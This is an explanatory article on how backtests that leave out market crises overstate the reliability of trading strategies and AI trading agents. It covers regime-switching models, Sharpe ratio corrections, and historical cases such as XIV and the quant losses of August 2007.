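# Backtests that leave out market crises: how they overstate the reliability of trading agents, and how to test for it

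## Backtests, trading agents and market crises

A backtest simulates a trading strategy on past market data. A program steps through a range of past dates, called the backtest window, simulates the trades the strategy would have placed, and tracks what the account would have been worth. Investment firms have long used backtests to decide which strategies to trade with real money. Researchers and private investors now also use them to test trading agents, which are programs that choose and place trades without a person approving each one.

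The result depends heavily on the window. Stock markets usually rise or fall by modest amounts, but occasionally they enter a crisis, a period of severe loss in which volatility is high and liquidity (the ease of selling without pushing the price down) is low. Autumn 2008 and March 2020 are the usual examples. A short window will probably contain no crisis, in which case the backtest provides no direct evidence of how the strategy performs in one.

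### How a backtest works

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a backtest in detail. In its benchmark, rta-bench-1, agents built on large language models trade 56 large US stocks. The benchmark uses a fixed set of files containing daily prices for the stocks and several index funds, along with news headlines and their publication times. After every fifth market close, the program gives the agent the information an investor could have known at that moment. The agent replies with orders, such as to put 8% of the account into one stock and sell half of another, or with an empty list, which leaves its holdings unchanged.

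A simulated order has no counterparty to agree a price with, so the program has to assume one. rta-bench-1 fills each order at the next day's opening price and charges 5 basis points (0.05%) plus a tenth of the gap between the previous close and that opening price. It also charges for market impact, the tendency of a large order to move the price against the trader. That charge equals the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of average daily volume. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of a day's volume, the most the benchmark allows, would cost another 0.2%. The benchmark uses the account's value at each close, after these costs, to calculate a series of daily returns. It then calculates the return, the volatility and the other summary scores from that series.

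*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, 80 of which tested an agent's own trades in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of these 80 reported explicit transaction costs, and the same number reported how orders turned into trades.

Timing can matter even more than costs. Wang tested a rule on 2026 data that bought a stock for one day after a headline about good earnings and sold it short (bet on a fall) after a bad one. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it traded at the next market open after each headline was published. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. The calendar-date version traded on them at a closing price set before anyone could read the news.

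### What the scores measure

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they vary around their average. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government bills pay) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Analysts usually annualize it. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak to the next low.

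An account that returns +3%, −1%, +3%, −1% and +1% over five months has an average monthly return of 1% and a standard deviation of 2%. Assuming a risk-free rate of zero, its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annualized ratio of about 1.7, which most investors would consider very good. The maximum drawdown is 1%. If the same strategy then loses 20% in a sixth month, the average drops to −2.5%, the standard deviation rises to 8.8%, the annualized Sharpe ratio falls to about −1.0, and the maximum drawdown rises to 20%.

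Even a full year of daily returns gives only a rough estimate of an agent's Sharpe ratio. Across 26 leaderboard entries, Wang found that the 95% confidence interval for a run's Sharpe ratio had a median width of 3.9. With an interval that wide, an agent with a measured ratio of 1 could easily have a true ratio below zero.

A return also has to be split by origin, because an account can make money simply by holding stocks while stocks rise. The standard tool is a regression of the agent's returns on the market's:

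agent's return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate) + noise

Beta is how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Leaving the risk-free rate aside, a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 tends to gain 12% when the market gains 10%, and to lose 12% when it loses 10%. Alpha is the return that remains after removing the effects of these exposures, and it might reflect skill. Wang's version of the regression also removes the effects of three investment styles, which favor small companies, growth companies and recent winners (momentum). In 91 runs of six language models, no alpha was statistically significant, and market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

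The choice of stocks can also inflate a backtest's results. Holding equal amounts of all 56 stocks in the benchmark, which takes no skill, returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The benchmark consists of companies that are large today, so it favors those that did well from 2020 on.

All of these quantities can change for the same agent when the market regime changes. A regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations (how closely assets move together) behave in a broadly stable way, and a change from one to another is called a regime shift. Wang's three test periods differ in regime. From January 2 to November 11, 2026, SPY rose 12.1% and never fell more than 8.9% from a peak. In 2022 it fell slowly, by 18.6%, as interest rates rose. The 2020 period contains a crash and a rebound. An agent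 that goes from the first kind of market into the last faces a distribution shift, which means that the data it trades on differ from the data its builders tested it on.

### Three kinds of trading agent

The oldest kind of trading agent follows fixed rules written by a person, such as holding an index fund while its price is above its 200-day average and holding cash otherwise. The same data always produce the same trades, so there is no need to repeat the backtest to average out chance. Simple rules are also hard to beat. In Wang's benchmark, a trend-following rule made more money than every language-model agent.

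Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with one that the program finds by trial and error. The designer specifies what the agent observes (such as recent prices and its own holdings), which trades it may make, and a reward, often profit minus a penalty for risk. The agent then trades through past data repeatedly, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Past data therefore shape the strategy before anyone tests it, and if those data contain no crisis, the algorithm never adjusts the parameters in response to one.

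The third kind of agent uses a large language model to decide what to buy and sell. In rta-bench-1, the model receives the state of the market, the current portfolio, and a line of indicators and news for each stock as text, and returns orders in a fixed format. Some research systems add a memory of past events or divide the work among several models in roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager. Others train the language model with reinforcement learning, so the categories overlap.

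Wang notes that the usual evidence for these systems is a backtest over a few months. Language models complicate such backtests in two further ways. They sample their answers, so the same agent can trade differently on the same days. Two runs of one model that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A model's training data may also contain information about the test period if that period falls before the training cutoff, the date when the data end.

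### The crises of 2008 and 2020

The S&P 500 fell 57% from its peak in October 2007 to its trough in March 2009, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession*. Recovering from a loss of that size takes a gain of about 133%. The index had fully recovered by April 2013, more than five years after the peak, according to *The 2008 Global Financial Crisis*, a page on fomodejavu, a market-history site for private investors.

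Volatility built up slowly before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. The usual gauge is the Cboe Volatility Index (VIX), which measures the movement in the S&P 500 that option prices imply for the next 30 days. According to *The VIX's Wild Ride* (2020), by the US securities industry trade association SIFMA, the index climbed into the 20s and then the 30s over more than a year before surging in October. Its highest close of the crisis was 80.86, on November 20.

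The crash of 2020 was shallower and much faster. SPY lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. The S&P 500 took only 16 sessions to fall its first 20%, the fastest such decline on record, according to *Current Stock Volatility Unheard Of*, an article published during the crash. The VIX was at 14.4 before the selling began. It closed at 82.69 on March 16, above its 2008 record, as the S&P 500 fell 12% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Stock market volatility tops financial crisis with VIX at record*. Steep falls triggered the market's automatic circuit breakers four times in eight sessions, halting all trading for 15 minutes each time. By August SPY had reached a new high.

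An agent that decides after every fifth close, as in rta-bench-1, would have made four or five decisions between the peak and the low of 2020. In the earlier crisis it would have made about 70, with many opportunities to buy back into a market that kept falling. A summary figure can also hide a crisis that the backtest window includes. In 2020, SPY gained 17.2% despite a drawdown of 33.7% during the year.

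### Trading agents in use

In 2026 people began handing money to such agents in large numbers. The US retail broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May, and announced on September 29 that more than 150,000 customers had opened an agentic trading account. The number of trading agents in the strict sense is probably lower, because some accounts may be idle and some customers may approve each trade themselves, which is the default setting in the newer agents that Robinhood builds into its app.

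The accounts are also a small part of the business. Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, according to the news outlet The Information, so roughly one in 185 had opened an agentic account. These accounts held more than $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to a Chinese translation of the company's October earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is an average of less than $2,000 per account, which many customers can afford to lose, though management also said adoption was accelerating.

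Agents had more autonomy in DX Terminal Pro, a cryptocurrency trading tournament. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a report from the laboratory that built the system, describes 3,505 user-funded accounts, each controlled by a language-model agent. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded real ether, a major cryptocurrency, for 12 memecoins (speculative tokens with little purpose beyond trading). About every five minutes, each agent chose to buy, sell or wait. Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit. That result is a poor guide to stock trading, because trades carried a 2.3% fee and the tournament periodically eliminated the weakest token, but the tournament shows that thousands of people will fund agents that act alone.

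Backtests are part of how traders deploy such agents. In its launch announcement of May 27, 2026, Robinhood gives the example of an active trader who backtests a mean-reversion strategy, which buys stocks after unusual falls to profit from a rebound, and then deploys it. The example does not specify the period the backtest covers. Robinhood also warns in the announcement that AI-driven strategies "may perform poorly under certain market conditions", and a strategy that buys falling stocks could easily do badly in a market like that of autumn 2008. Live trading had not tested the agents in a crisis by mid-November either, since the deepest fall in SPY in 2026 up to that point was 8.9%, about a quarter of the 2020 drawdown.

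Barton and colleagues also have data on how agents perform as markets become more volatile. In their second system, users' agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date. They traded at live prices, mostly with play money. The team sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been in the previous 24 hours. The agents' median leverage was five times the money at stake in every group, so they did not reduce it as volatility rose. In the calmest group, the median position lost 10.6 basis points, and the exchange's rules forced 0.7% of positions to close because losses had used up the collateral. In the most volatile group, the median loss was 98.2 basis points and 4.3% of positions were forced to close.

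The median loss grew ninefold between calm and lively markets, even though these were ordinary differences over less than two months, far short of a crisis. A test confined to the calmest group would have missed this increase. A good score from a period without a crisis may accurately describe how an agent behaves in ordinary markets, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in a crisis.

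## How much a window without a crisis flatters a strategy

A simple model gives a sense of how large the error can be. Suppose every month is either calm or a crisis month, and a strategy has one average return and standard deviation in calm months and a different pair in crisis months. If p is the share of crisis months, the strategy's long-run figures are:

overall mean = (1 − p) × calm mean + p × crisis mean

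overall variance = (1 − p) × calm variance + p × crisis variance + p × (1 − p) × (calm mean − crisis mean)²

The first two terms of the variance average the variation within calm months and within crisis months. The last term comes from the difference between the two means. A backtest on calm months gives only the calm mean and the calm variance, so it omits the crisis losses and that last term.

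### Two strategies in the wrong order

This example compares two invented strategies, assuming a risk-free rate of zero and that 2% of months are crisis months, or about one every four years. Strategy A earns an average of 1% in calm months, with a standard deviation of 2%, and loses an average of 20% in crisis months, with a standard deviation of 5%. Strategy B has the same standard deviations but earns an average of 0.7% in calm months and loses an average of 3% in crisis months.

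A's overall mean is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 20% = 0.58% a month. Its variance, in squared percentage points, is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 25 + 0.0196 × 21² = 13.06, so its standard deviation is 3.61% and its annual Sharpe ratio is 0.56. The same calculation for B gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return, calm months | 1.00% | 0.70% |
| Average monthly return, all months | 0.58% | 0.63% |
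| Standard deviation, calm months | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Standard deviation, all months | 3.61% | 2.17% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio, calm months | 1.73 | 1.21 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio, all months | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Calm data overstate A's Sharpe ratio threefold and B's by about a fifth, so anyone who compares the two on calm data will probably prefer the worse one. A longer calm period makes this mistake more likely. If the two strategies' returns are independent, A has the higher measured ratio in about 73% of comparisons over 36 calm months and in about 87% over ten calm years.

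The same thing happens on a larger scale when a developer tries hundreds of versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score. Taking on crash risk is one of the easier ways to raise a score in a calm market, so the chosen version is likely to resemble A even if nobody intended it. Reinforcement learning on calm-market data automates this selection.

The 2% figure is an assumption, but the ranking does not depend much on it. B has the higher Sharpe ratio whenever crisis months make up more than about 0.64% of all months, or one month in 13 years.

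### The chance of missing every crisis

If each month has a 2% chance of being a crisis month, independently of the others, a window of n months contains no crisis with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is 89% for six months and 48% for three years.

In real markets, however, crisis months tend to follow one another, as they did in autumn 2008. The same 2% of months then form fewer episodes with longer gaps between them, so a window is more likely to miss every crisis. If a crisis lasts three months on average and crisis months still make up 2% of the total, the chance that a crisis month follows a calm one is only 0.68%. The probability that a window of n months contains no crisis is then 0.98 × 0.9932ⁿ⁻¹.

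| Length of window | No crisis, independent months | No crisis, three-month crises |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 95% |
| 1 year | 78% | 91% |
| 3 years | 48% | 77% |
| 5 years | 30% | 66% |
| 10 years | 9% | 43% |

Research on language-model agents mostly uses windows from the top of this table. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers, ten of which tested trading on real market prices and gave complete dates. In eight of those ten, the longest continuous test was shorter than a year.

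Backtests give the correct mean return for A when averaged over every possible window. If months are independent, 48% of three-year windows contain no crisis, and A's return in them averages about 1% a month. The other 52% contain at least one crisis month, and A's return in them averages about 0.19%, which is too low. The weighted average of the two groups is the true 0.58%. The overstatement arises when someone relies on one window that happens to be calm, or picks strategies and windows by their scores.

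### What a clean record can rule out

A record without a crisis gives some information about how often crises happen. If crises begin at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so n years without a crisis are compatible with any rate up to about 3/n per year at 95% confidence. For example, three years without a crisis are compatible with an average of up to one crisis a year, and ten years with up to three per decade.

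This is a weak guarantee for Strategy A, whose average return turns negative if more than one month in 21 is a crisis month. Even if months were independent, it would take 62 months without a crisis to rule out such a frequency with 95% confidence. Ruling out every crisis frequency at which Strategy B has the better Sharpe ratio would take about 39 years without a crisis. Clustering of crisis months makes both periods longer.

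Estimating how often a rare event occurs takes far more data than setting an upper limit on its frequency. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) uses the example of an event with a true probability of 5% a year. To estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point, an analyst would need 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of observations.

Stock index data go back much further than the agent's own backtest, which makes an assumed crisis frequency such as 2% easier to defend. But neither index data nor a calm backtest window shows what this particular agent would lose in a crisis. At a frequency of 2%, every additional 10 percentage points of loss in the average crisis month lowers the long-run return by 0.2 points a month, or 2.4 points a year.

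### Corrections to the Sharpe ratio

Researchers have developed several corrections for backtests that look too good. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced, turns a measured ratio into the probability that the true ratio exceeds some threshold:

PSR = Φ[ (SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

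SR is the measured ratio per period (here monthly, not annualized), SR* is the threshold, n is the number of returns, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution. Skewness is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator and so reduce confidence in a good ratio. Because the plain Sharpe ratio has no such adjustment, it inflates the apparent skill of strategies with rare, large losses, as *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) points out.

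The adjustment works only if the sample includes the large losses. Suppose an analyst has 36 calm months of Strategy A, with normally distributed returns (skewness 0, kurtosis 3) and a measured monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If the threshold is A's true monthly ratio, 0.16, the PSR is about 97%, so the analyst would be 97% confident that A's ratio is higher than it really is.

Over the long run, A's returns have a skewness of about −4.2 and a kurtosis of about 29. Putting those values into the formula lowers the result to 82%, which is still far too high because the measured ratio is wrong. The analyst also cannot calculate the long-run skewness and kurtosis from calm months.

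Solving the same formula for n gives a minimum track record, the number of returns needed to show that the true ratio exceeds the threshold. For A, 14 calm months are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the ratio is above zero. The earlier calculation for unseen events required 62 clean months to rule out a negative average return. The two numbers differ because the track-record formula assumes that the calm months are a fair sample of all months.

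The deflated Sharpe ratio deals with selection. If a developer tries many versions of an agent and reports the best, luck alone will produce a good score. Lo calculates that the best of 30 funds with no skill at all will on average score 2.04 standard deviations above zero. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use the PSR formula but raise the threshold to the score that luck would produce:

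SR* = √V × [ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)) ]

N is the number of independent trials, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For 30 trials, the bracketed term is 2.07, close to Lo's figure.

The number of trials depends on how the developer selects a result. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times produces 60 results. A developer who picks the configuration with the best average has chosen among 12 options, while one who picks the best single run has chosen from a larger set, although the 60 results are not 60 independent trials.

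Suppose A was the best of ten independent trials over 36 calm months, and the trials' monthly Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.17, about what chance alone would produce. The threshold becomes 0.27 a month, or 0.93 a year, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 90%. Over 60 calm months, chance alone would produce a smaller spread, so the threshold falls to 0.70 a year and the deflated Sharpe ratio rises to 98%. A's true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.56 is below both thresholds.

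The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is a test of the selection process itself. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define it as the probability that the version with the best score on the data used for selection ranks below the median on other data. Their procedure for estimating it has four steps:

1. Put the returns of all N versions in a table, with one column per version and one row per date.
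2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. Sixteen blocks, which Bailey and colleagues consider reasonable in most cases, can form two halves in 12,870 ways.
3. For each split, find the version with the best score in one half and its rank in the other half, counting from the worst. Divide that rank by N + 1 to get a relative rank, ω.
4. Calculate ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative when the chosen version falls below the median. The PBO is the share of splits with a negative value.

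They suggest that the usual practice would be to reject a strategy when its PBO exceeds 5%. The method can expose a worthless selection process. In one of their examples, the chosen versions had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in the half of the data used for selection, but about 78% of them had a negative ratio in the other half, and the PBO was 74%.

If the whole table comes from calm months, though, both halves of every split do too. A really is better than B in calm markets, so a longer calm window makes A beat B more consistently in both halves and brings the PBO closer to zero. A low PBO is also weak evidence of profit, since the chosen version can rank well among versions that all lose money.

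*Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio when turbulent days tend to cluster. This should help when the sample contains some turbulence, but the inputs still come from the returns in that sample.

All of these corrections are worth using, because picking a lucky winner is a common error. Xu and colleagues found no paper in their sample that calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio or a PBO, or corrected for the number of trials in any other way. But a strategy can pass all of these tests, as A does, even though its losses in a crisis were never tested.

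### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo built an example of such a strategy from real market prices. His imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, started with $10 million and traded from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund grew by a factor of 27, while the S&P 500 grew by a factor of 3.7. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36.

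The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500. A put option pays its buyer if the index ends below an agreed level, the strike price. The seller acts like an insurer, collecting a premium and paying out after a large fall. The strike prices were about 7% below the current index level, and the options expired within three months.

On December 20, 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 option contracts with a strike price of 360 for $4.625 per unit of the index. Each contract covered 100 units. By January 17, the index had risen to 419 and the option's price had dropped to $1.125. The fund's profit on the 230,000 units was $805,000, or 8.1% in the first month.

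A 20% fall in the index, to about 310, before the options expired in March would have been smaller and slower than the 2020 crash. The fund would still have owed about $50 per unit on the same position, or $11.6 million. After subtracting the premium of about $1.1 million, it would have lost $10.5 million, more than its entire capital.

Nothing of that size happened in the window. The index's worst month was August 1998, when Russia's default on its government debt unsettled markets and the S&P 500 fell 8.9%. The fund lost 18.3% that month and 16.2% the next, a combined loss of 31.5%. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. The backtest therefore included a period of stress, and the drawdown would have given an investor some warning. But judging by the annual figures, the fund would have seemed able to go through a crisis and come out well ahead.

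Lo does not argue that selling this kind of insurance is always wrong. Catastrophe reinsurers do it for a living, but they study the possible losses and hold reserves to match. Real hedge funds may resemble the example more than their descriptions suggest. In *Hedge funds still aren't worth the money*, Klement reports a monthly correlation of 0.83 between an index of put-selling returns and a global hedge fund index.

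Spreading money over several strategies offers less protection than it appears to in calm data. Lo models two funds whose returns are unrelated in ordinary months but share a common shock in rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe occurs in one month out of 1,000 and the shock has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary returns, the correlation between the funds is about 0.91 during a catastrophe but less than 0.01 over the whole history.

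Averages can hide market exposure in the same way. Lo estimated that an index of hedge funds investing in emerging-market stocks had a beta of 0.16 when the S&P 500 was rising and 1.49 when it was falling. The first figure alone would make the funds look almost independent of the market.

### The collapse of XIV

XIV was a real product with a similar weakness. Credit Suisse issued it as an exchange-traded note, a debt security that trades like a stock. Its value moved each day opposite to an index of short-term VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX, so holders made money when expected volatility fell.

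XIV began trading in November 2010. It mostly rose until early 2018, with temporary drops during volatility spikes in 2011, 2015 and 2016, according to the US appeals court opinion in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (Second Circuit, 2021). *Material Misrepresentations in XIV's Prospectus Led to $700 Million in Losses* (McCann, Meng and colleagues, 2018) points out that the run-up in 2017 coincided with a long period of low volatility. By the end of January 2018, XIV had more than seven years of actual trading behind it, a longer record than most backtests of trading agents provide.

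On Monday, February 5, the S&P 500 fell about 4%. XIV's calculated value fell from $108.37 at the previous close to $72.59 by 4 p.m., and the worst of its fall came in the next 15 minutes. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), an analysis by the Bank for International Settlements, explains how this happened.

Issuers of notes and funds like XIV held short positions in VIX futures, and when futures prices rose they had to buy futures before the end of the day to limit their exposure. Issuers of leveraged products that bet on higher volatility also had to buy, to keep their exposure at the promised multiple. Other traders expected this buying and began bidding up prices at around 3:30 p.m. Higher prices then forced the issuers to buy even more. At 4:08 p.m., traders exchanged about 116,000 contracts, roughly a quarter of the whole market, within one minute.

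XIV's closing value fell 96% in one day, to $4.22. Its terms allowed Credit Suisse to end the product after a one-day fall of 80% or more, and the bank paid holders $5.99 per note later that month. Investors filed a lawsuit that accused the bank of deliberately causing the collapse through its own trades, and their complaint put the losses at about $1.8 billion. A lower court dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived part of it.

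The note's history was a poor guide to the possible loss. According to the complaint, past data implied that a 4% fall in the S&P 500 should raise VIX futures prices by 15% to 25%, and XIV would have lost about the same percentage. Prices rose by nearly 100%. The S&P 500 also fell far less that day than in the crashes of 2008 and 2020, so a strategy can suffer a catastrophic loss without a market-wide crisis.

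Credit Suisse had warned investors in the prospectus that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero". Because returns compound, an investment can lose nearly all its value in the long run even if its average return is positive. A strategy that gains 3% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 96% in the remaining one has an average return of 2% a month and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.7, with the disaster included. But 99 gains of 3% multiply an account by about 19, and a loss of 96% divides it by 25, so the account ends the 100 months about a quarter smaller than it began. For strategies that can lose nearly everything, even a correctly calculated Sharpe ratio therefore overstates performance.

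### Strategies that gain in a crisis

By contrast, leaving out crises makes a strategy that profits from them look worse than it is. Such strategies include buying put options and some trend-following rules that sell short as prices fall. *Crash Risk*, by the asset manager Acadian, describes a choice between hedging against crashes and collecting the extra return that investors earn for bearing crash risk. A calm window makes hedging look like a waste of money and the extra return look like skill.

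A hypothetical Strategy C loses 0.1% in an average calm month and gains 15% in an average crisis month, with the same standard deviations as A and B. Its annual Sharpe ratio on calm data is −0.17, so most developers would discard it, although its ratio over all months is +0.23.

C is more valuable in combination with A. Suppose an investor puts half the money in each and rebalances monthly, and that the two strategies' returns are independent within each kind of month. On calm data, adding C appears to do harm, because the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.73 for A alone to 1.10 for the mixture. With crises included, adding C raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.56 to 0.88, because C's gains offset most of A's crisis losses.

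Poor results in a calm window are no reason to give an agent the benefit of the doubt. Its developer may say the losses pay for protection in a crisis, but a calm window can't show whether they do. C's 15% gain would need testing on crisis data just as much as A's 20% loss.

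## Why strategies built in calm markets can fail in a crisis

The calculations for Strategies A, B and C used assumed crisis results. Real crisis losses occur partly because the agent has to act on data unlike the data it learned from, and partly because many traders may have to sell at once.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

An agent turns inputs, such as recent returns and volatility, into trades. In a crisis, those inputs can move far outside the range of the data used to build the agent, a change statisticians call covariate shift. An agent built on years in which the VIX stayed below 30 has no examples of markets with the VIX above 80, where it closed on March 16, 2020.

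Trading costs can also rise above their usual range. A strategy that earns 10 basis points per trade before costs makes money if the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) costs it 4 basis points, but loses money if the spread costs it 20. *FineFT* (2025), which trains reinforcement-learning agents to trade futures, found that the market data its agents receive jumped suddenly in autumn 2022, and warns that such a change can expose agents to conditions they never met in training.

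In the other kind of shift, often called concept drift, the inputs look familiar but different returns follow them. Suppose that in calm markets a stock that falls 2% in a day regains 0.3% the next day on average, so an agent learns to buy after falls. In a crisis, the same 2% fall may precede another fall of 0.5% because sellers have not finished selling. The agent buys in both cases because the input is the same.

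Concept drift can happen without a crisis. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained agents to hedge call options, which gain value when the S&P 500 rises, by selling the index short. The agents learned to sell less than they would under the standard Black–Scholes formula. Expected volatility usually rises when the index falls, which supports the option's price, so the Black–Scholes hedge is often too large. The smaller hedge helped in most test years from 2015 to 2023, but in 2023 the link between the index and volatility was unusually weak, and the smaller hedge made results more variable.

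### A model with two regimes

The standard mathematical description of regime shifts is the regime-switching model of the economist James Hamilton. In its simplest form, the market is either calm or in crisis, and each regime has its own average return and standard deviation:

calm: return = μ₀ + σ₀ × noise

crisis: return = μ₁ + σ₁ × noise

In each period, a calm market enters a crisis with probability q, and a crisis ends with probability s. On average, a crisis lasts 1/s periods, and crises make up a fraction q / (q + s) of all periods. The earlier calculation with three-month crises is an example of this model with q = 0.68% and s = 1/3 per month.

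Nobody can observe the regime directly, so the model estimates the probability of a crisis from returns. Suppose the standard deviation of daily returns is 0.8% in calm markets and 3% in a crisis, the average return is zero in both, and q, the daily probability of moving from calm to crisis, is 0.1%. Under a normal distribution, a 3% fall is about 183 times as likely on a crisis day as on a calm one. One such fall raises the probability of a crisis from 0.1% to about 15%. If crises last 60 trading days on average, a second 3% fall the next day raises it to about 97%.

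That calculation requires a value for σ₁, which calm data cannot provide. If all n periods in a sample are calm, the log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of parameters fits the data, is

Σ log f(return; μ₀, σ₀) + (n − 1) × log(1 − q)

where f is the normal density. The formula does not contain μ₁, σ₁ or s, so any values for the depth, volatility and length of a crisis fit the sample equally well. The best-fitting q is zero.

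Software that has to find two regimes will probably find two even in calm data. It might split the sample into very quiet days and slightly less quiet ones and label the second group "high volatility". An agent that relies on this label would prepare for a bad regime with daily moves of perhaps 1.2%.

### What changes in a crisis

Diversification weakens because assets start to fall together. For an equal-weighted portfolio of N stocks that all have volatility σ and a correlation of ρ with each other:

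portfolio variance = σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

Suppose an equally weighted portfolio holds 50 stocks, each with a daily volatility of 1.5%, and the correlation between any two is 0.2. The portfolio's daily volatility is then 0.7%. If each stock's volatility triples to 4.5% and the correlation rises to 0.8, the portfolio's volatility rises to 4.0%, nearly six times as high. An agent that sized its positions using the new volatilities but the old correlation would take about twice as much risk as it intended.

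Holding several cryptocurrencies offered little protection on October 10, 2025. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) covers almost two years of hourly prices for AAVE, SUI and ETC. All three had their worst hour of the period at the same time that evening, falling about 14%, 22% and 28% (log returns of −15.4%, −24.9% and −32.5%). An account split equally among them would have lost about 21% in that hour.

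Liquidity dries up for a related reason. Much of it comes from market makers, who offer to buy and sell all day and earn the spread. They may have to hold what they buy until another buyer arrives, and the risk of doing so grows with volatility. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard penalty for this risk, proportional to the variance of the price times the square of the holding. If volatility quadruples, a market maker has to cut its holdings to a quarter to keep the penalty the same. Market makers may also withdraw abruptly. In a theoretical model in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), they leave suddenly once there is enough money in trend-following strategies, and return only after that amount has fallen well below the level at which they left.

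Borrowing then forces some traders to sell into this thinner market. For example, a fund with $1 million of its own money and $4 million of stocks has a leverage of four. If prices fall 5%, it has $3.8 million of stocks and $0.8 million of its own money, so its leverage rises to 4.75. To get back to four, it would need to sell $0.6 million of stocks. If the lender reacts to higher volatility by lowering the limit to three, the fund has to sell $1.4 million in total, or 37% of its stocks. Those sales push prices down further, which can trigger more margin calls (lenders' demands for more collateral), a cycle economists call a liquidity spiral.

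The spiral is worse when many funds hold the same positions (crowding). A fund's backtest does not show crowding because it simulates only that fund's orders. Good backtest results may even contribute to crowding, since other firms test similar ideas on the same historical data and reach similar conclusions.

### The quant losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the world lost large amounts in three days while the wider stock market barely moved. These funds used computer models to buy some stocks and sell short an equal value of others, which left them with almost no exposure to overall market movements (beta). Press reports put individual funds' losses for the month so far at between 5% and 30%. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

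The funds did not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Every day it buys the previous day's losers and sells short the previous day's winners, across about 3,700 US stocks:

weight of a stock = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

The strategy makes money when prices reverse and loses when they keep moving in the same direction. It had worked every year since 1995, although its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Its annual Sharpe ratio in 2006 was still 4.47.

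The strategy then lost 1.16% on Tuesday, August 7, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. The S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days and fell 2.95% on Thursday. The strategy gained 5.92% on Friday.

Real funds used leverage, which made these figures much larger. As returns declined, a fund had to borrow more to keep paying investors the same returns. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006, matching the strategy's 1998 return took leverage of about 8:1, meaning $4 of stocks bought and $4 sold short for each dollar of capital.

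| August 2007 | Without extra leverage | At 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

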